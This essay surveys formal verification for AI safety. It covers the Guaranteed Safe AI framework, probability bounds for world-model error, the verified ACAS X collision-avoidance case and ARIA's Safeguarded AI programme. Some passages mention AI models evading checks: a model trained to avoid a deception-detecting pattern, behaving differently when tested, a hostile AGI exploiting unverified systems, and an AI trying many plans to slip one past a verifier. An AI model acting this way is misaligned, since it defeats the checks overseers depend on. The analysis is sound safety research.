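Scale is one of two separate obstacles that prevent proofs about large language models. AI systems can already write competitive verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, and they may find better ways to split a problem or explain a network. Proofs with millions of lines are also now feasible. But branch-and-bound can need exponentially many cases, and checking even simple requirements on networks is NP-complete, so faster tools won't be enough for every network. They could still help with networks that people have designed or trained to be easy to verify.

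The other obstacle would remain even if proofs were easy to produce. Nobody has a formula over a network's weights or tokens that is true exactly when the network is deceptive, or when it is helpful. The same tokens, "All tests passed," are honest or false depending on whether the tests passed. Formulas over the weights have a similar problem. Researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that is usually strong when a model writes falsehoods, and a verifier might prove that this activity stays below some limit. But only experiments can show whether the pattern corresponds to deception, and the answer may differ for new inputs or for a model trained to avoid the pattern.

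The oracles in BEAVER are substitutes for the same reason. "Toxic" means that a particular classifier scores the text at least 0.5, and "private" means one of 3,294 listed email addresses. A reply that reveals someone's home address would pass the privacy check. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle.

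Local robustness starts with a photograph that a person has already labeled, so it doesn't require a definition of "cat". A similar approach might work for some alignment-relevant behavior. The competition's new specification format can express requirements that compare several runs of one network, so a specification could require a model to choose the same action whether or not a prompt contains a particular sign that the model is being tested. A model that behaves equally badly in both cases would pass, as with the comparison of scores on safety research.

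### Extracting what the network has learned

If a network is too hard to verify, people could use it to write a program and deploy only the program. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms and then having AI express them as formally verified code. In his analogy, an expert who has found a new way to fly a rocket writes down the method instead of steering the rocket.

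The proposal depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, from none in cats, which cannot code, to a modest part in people. In early work on very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automatically extracted programs for 32 of 62 tasks in 2024. This is limited evidence about large language models, whose knowledge of people and everyday situations may not reduce to a compact algorithm. Translating the weights literally into code would be easy, but the resulting program would be as hard to verify as the network.

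Extraction is most promising for tasks with a clear specification, such as controlling a machine, sorting data or encrypting messages. For these tasks, it removes the obstacle of scale, because people run the extracted program instead of the network. For an assistant that advises patients or negotiates with suppliers, the lack of a definition of honest advice would still be an obstacle.

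## Proving effects in the physical and social world

Tegmark's idea of running verified programs instead of networks is part of a more ambitious plan, in which proofs would also cover AI systems' effects on the world. Whether an AI stays within a payment limit depends only on its recorded actions, but whether a drug harms nobody depends on what happens in people's bodies. Proving such a claim about a drug requires a world model, a formal model of the environment in which the AI acts. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

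### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task people can. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. They expect that a hostile AGI will very likely find and exploit weaknesses in any system that has no proof of safety.

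They want to build the checks into machines. A processor would run only code that carries a proof that it meets the processor's specification, and other devices would check a formal condition before acting. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. The checks would stop them at every stage. The design software would reject designs that are not provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

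This argument gives good reasons to want proofs, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, since a system can be safe even if no one has proved it. Omohundro has replied that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property that holds has a proof. That overstates the theorem, which covers only statements that follow from the chosen axioms. Some programs are safe even though their safety can't be proved from those axioms.

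Such programs are rare, so a more practical difficulty is that "provably impossible" means impossible according to a model. The seL4 proof, for example, did not cover timing leaks. The specification also matters, because a proof guarantees nothing beyond it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the correct code would have been valid throughout.

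### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed these ideas into a general framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts:

- The world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output.
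- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For DNA synthesis, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

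Dalrymple and colleagues give each part its own scale of rigor. A higher level would provide more safety if somebody managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
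| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses trained networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
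| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
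| 9 | | | A proved bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only the top three levels of verifier give strong guarantees. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The proof of the limit on an agent's total payments makes no assumption about how suppliers or banks behave, so it comes close to level 5 for world models but cannot show whether a payment does any good.

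People are especially hard to model, and a precise model of their behavior would itself amount to an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover every possibility. A model for a self-driving car could let pedestrians walk in any direction at up to three meters per second. But if the model lets pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment, only a car that never moves can be proven safe.

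### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the world model is adequate for some use except with probability *d*. Suppose also that the verifier has proved that, when the model is adequate, the probability of harm is at most *e*. Harm can occur in either case, so

P(harm) = P(harm and model adequate) + P(harm and model inadequate) ≤ *e* + *d*.

If *e* is one in a billion and *d* is 1%, the bound is 1.0000001%. Reducing *e* to one in a trillion with a better proof would barely change the bound, but halving *d* with a better model would nearly halve it. The true risk may be lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But even if only one model failure in ten leads to harm, the risk is about 0.1%, a million times *e*.

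Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With one step per minute and ε equal to one in ten thousand, this is 99.4% for an hour but 86.6% for a day. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, recommends certifying a system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. Verifying again helps only if people use the pauses to compare the model with what has happened. Otherwise, the probabilities from 24 one-hour certificates still multiply to 86.6%.

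The value of *d* also depends on who chooses the actions. Suppose the model wrongly rates 1% of harmful plans as safe, and its errors are independent. A person who proposes one harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting it past the verifier. An AI that tries 500 has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to cause harm, since a plan that looks both safe and unusually effective may look that way because of an error in the model.

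Comparing the model's predictions with observations gives an estimate of *d*, but this requires as many trials as software testing does. About 300 trials without a failure show that *d* is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, all resembling the situations in which the AI will act. Well-tested physical laws already have a great deal of evidence behind them, but for most other models *d* will be much larger than *e*.

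One of the two main ways to lower *d* is to make the model more cautious, so that it covers more of what might happen. Ammann stresses that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

The other is to watch for signs that the model is failing and switch to a simpler backup system. If a monitor catches a share *c* of model failures in time, and the backup is safe whenever it takes over, the bound becomes *e* + (1 − *c*)*d*. With *c* = 99% and *d* = 1%, the second term is one in ten thousand. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor reduces the risk when it isn't. This answers critics who have objected that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor.

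### A world model for two aircraft

Aircraft collision avoidance shows what an adequate physical model looks like. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. (The ACAS Xu networks that researchers verified with Reluplex belong to a version for unmanned aircraft.) ACAS X relies mainly on a table that scores each possible piece of advice in 648 billion situations, which differ in factors like the distance between the aircraft and their vertical speeds.

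The table was too large to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out where the other aircraft, called the intruder, has to be for each type of advice to be safe. They proved these regions correct and then compared them with the table. "Safe" means that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The main assumptions are:

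- The horizontal speed and direction of the aircraft relative to each other stay constant.
- The intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot starts to follow the advice within a set time, usually five seconds, and changes vertical speed at no less than a set rate, usually a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

Suppose the advice is to climb. The pilot may climb faster than required but not more slowly, so the lowest possible path is the one on which the pilot does the minimum. That path is a parabola until the aircraft reaches the required speed, and then a straight line. If *h*(*t*) is the height on this path after *t* seconds, the advice is safe when

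at every time *t*, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally, or the intruder is more than 100 feet below *h*(*t*).

Checking a single path therefore answers the question for the infinitely many paths the pilot might take. The researchers checked the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion.

The comparison exposed some bad advice in the table. In one case, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching at 200 feet per second, so they will pass after 20 seconds. The first is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25. If both keep those vertical speeds, the first aircraft gains 660 feet, the intruder loses 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. But the table advised the first pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off at once gains only about 70 feet, and the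 intruder passes roughly 30 feet above. The developers of ACAS X had found the same fault through simulation and were already correcting it.

ACAS X can also change its advice during an encounter, so the researchers proved a second theorem, under which advice passes if later advice can still prevent a near collision. They checked all 648 billion situations against it under 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, using ten computers for about eight days. Depending on the assumptions, the table's advice failed in 32 to 899 million situations where other advice would have passed. That is at most 0.14% of the total, and some of these failures may be false alarms because the test is conservative.

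In one of the failures, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advised the pilot of the lower aircraft to keep descending. An immediate climb would have prevented a near collision, but by the time new advice could take effect, neither climbing nor descending faster would reliably have done so.

The results also show that a more cautious model leaves more situations in which no advice can pass. With the slowest pilot reactions, there were 11.6 billion such situations when the researchers assumed that pilots hardly change their vertical speed before responding. The number rose to 14.2 billion when they assumed that pilots might accelerate up or down during that time, at up to half the acceleration of gravity.

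Jeannin and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and checked only the situations listed in the table, not the ones in between, for which ACAS X interpolates. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxed another assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can maneuver independently. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive a formula for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X model to show how a safety proof carries over when someone replaces one description of the region with an equivalent one.

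This model works because the physics is simple and the pilot's behavior can be described by a delay and a range of accelerations. People can measure how often reality departs from the model by checking flight recordings for late responses and unexpected turns. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the predecessor of ACAS X and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the controller, so a theorem that assumes pilots obey the system doesn't apply to that flight.

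### Biology, society and hardware

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both the 2023 and 2024 proposals, argues that the most serious AI threats are nothing like two aircraft in flight. Biology has no complete set of symbolic rules, and society is even further from having one. Dickson compares the proposals with the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, parts of which engineers formally checked. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

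Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything that happens under ordinary conditions on Earth, and that engineers routinely turn such laws into reliable design rules. He adds that people don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. This is a good answer for chips, locks and power supplies, but a much weaker one for the human body, which wasn't designed to be verifiable and whose response to a new drug nobody can calculate from particle physics.

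DNA synthesis has become the main test case in this dispute. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. He says he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe.

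That version is feasible because it is a boundary property. The proof needs no biology because the board's judgment replaces the world model, but this means the verified machine would not catch an error by the board. This version is also a smaller claim than the one in the 2023 paper, where design software would reject anything not provably safe for humans.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version, which would show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein the virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious model. But it would require a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact with viral proteins, and it wouldn't cover toxins or crop diseases.

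Dickson also objects that predictions need accurate data about the starting conditions, which are often unavailable. Ammann replies that researchers can model a range of possible conditions and prove that a quantity stays within limits for all of them. This works better when uncertainty grows slowly. A small range stays small in a stable system but grows exponentially in a chaotic one, such as the weather. If the range doubles at every step, an uncertainty of one millimeter exceeds a kilometer after 20 steps. The bounds are still correct, but they exclude so little that hardly any action can be proved safe.

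A valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of someone is the one the proof describes. Dickson doubts that users could check this. Ammann suggests combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to one exact system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with the sensors. A signature can confirm that a program is the verified one without ruling out changes to the chip, so these measures reduce the problem to trusting a smaller piece of hardware.

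Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, and would rather have people spend the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't succeed. Ammann et al. reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can then examine and measure the assumptions, as they can with pilots' reaction times. That makes *d* easier to estimate, though not necessarily small.

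Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so models that accurate must be possible. But such an AI would only need to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, while a verifier has to account for every way a permitted action could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

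Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as running power grids and supply chains. She accepts that it does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. That excludes most questions of honest reporting and manipulation. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that they are needed. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could still add up, particularly if they protect the infrastructure that a hostile AI would attack.

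### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest practical attempt to build such guarantees is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. People and AI models would write the world model together, other AI models would search for proofs, and a verified checker would make the final decision.

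Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would change how governments and companies saw their choices. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they initially believed that AI with such guarantees would take 30 years to develop and yield 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. If the programme changed those estimates to 13 years and 6%, each would have good reason to cooperate as long as the others did.

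In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA canceled £18 million in funding for one organization to train AI models for the programme's gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The large AI-written software proofs of 2026 suggest that he was right. Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, as ARIA announced, and Ammann now directs it.

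Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million to software tools that teams of AI agents can use to build and check formal models. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and failures, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build important software with machine-checked security proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. One candidate is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment once communicated over dedicated wires and now often uses the internet.

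This is a sensible place to start, because a program's environment is mostly other programs and machines that people designed and documented. The world model can still omit something, such as timing, but *d* should be far smaller than for an epidemic.

Ammann describes progress from there along two axes. "Scope" is the range of systems that can be modeled, from ordinary software to systems with continuous motion, chance, human operators or neural networks. "Scale" is how close a verified product comes to everyday use, from toy examples to systems that survive updates and attacks. Her list of systems to model ranges from cryptographic libraries and processors, through medical devices, water treatment, airspace management and vaccine supply chains, to epidemics and the climate.

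Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model are consistent with each other and that its forecast follows from its assumptions, but not that people will behave as the model assumes. They may well change their behavior once they hear the forecast.
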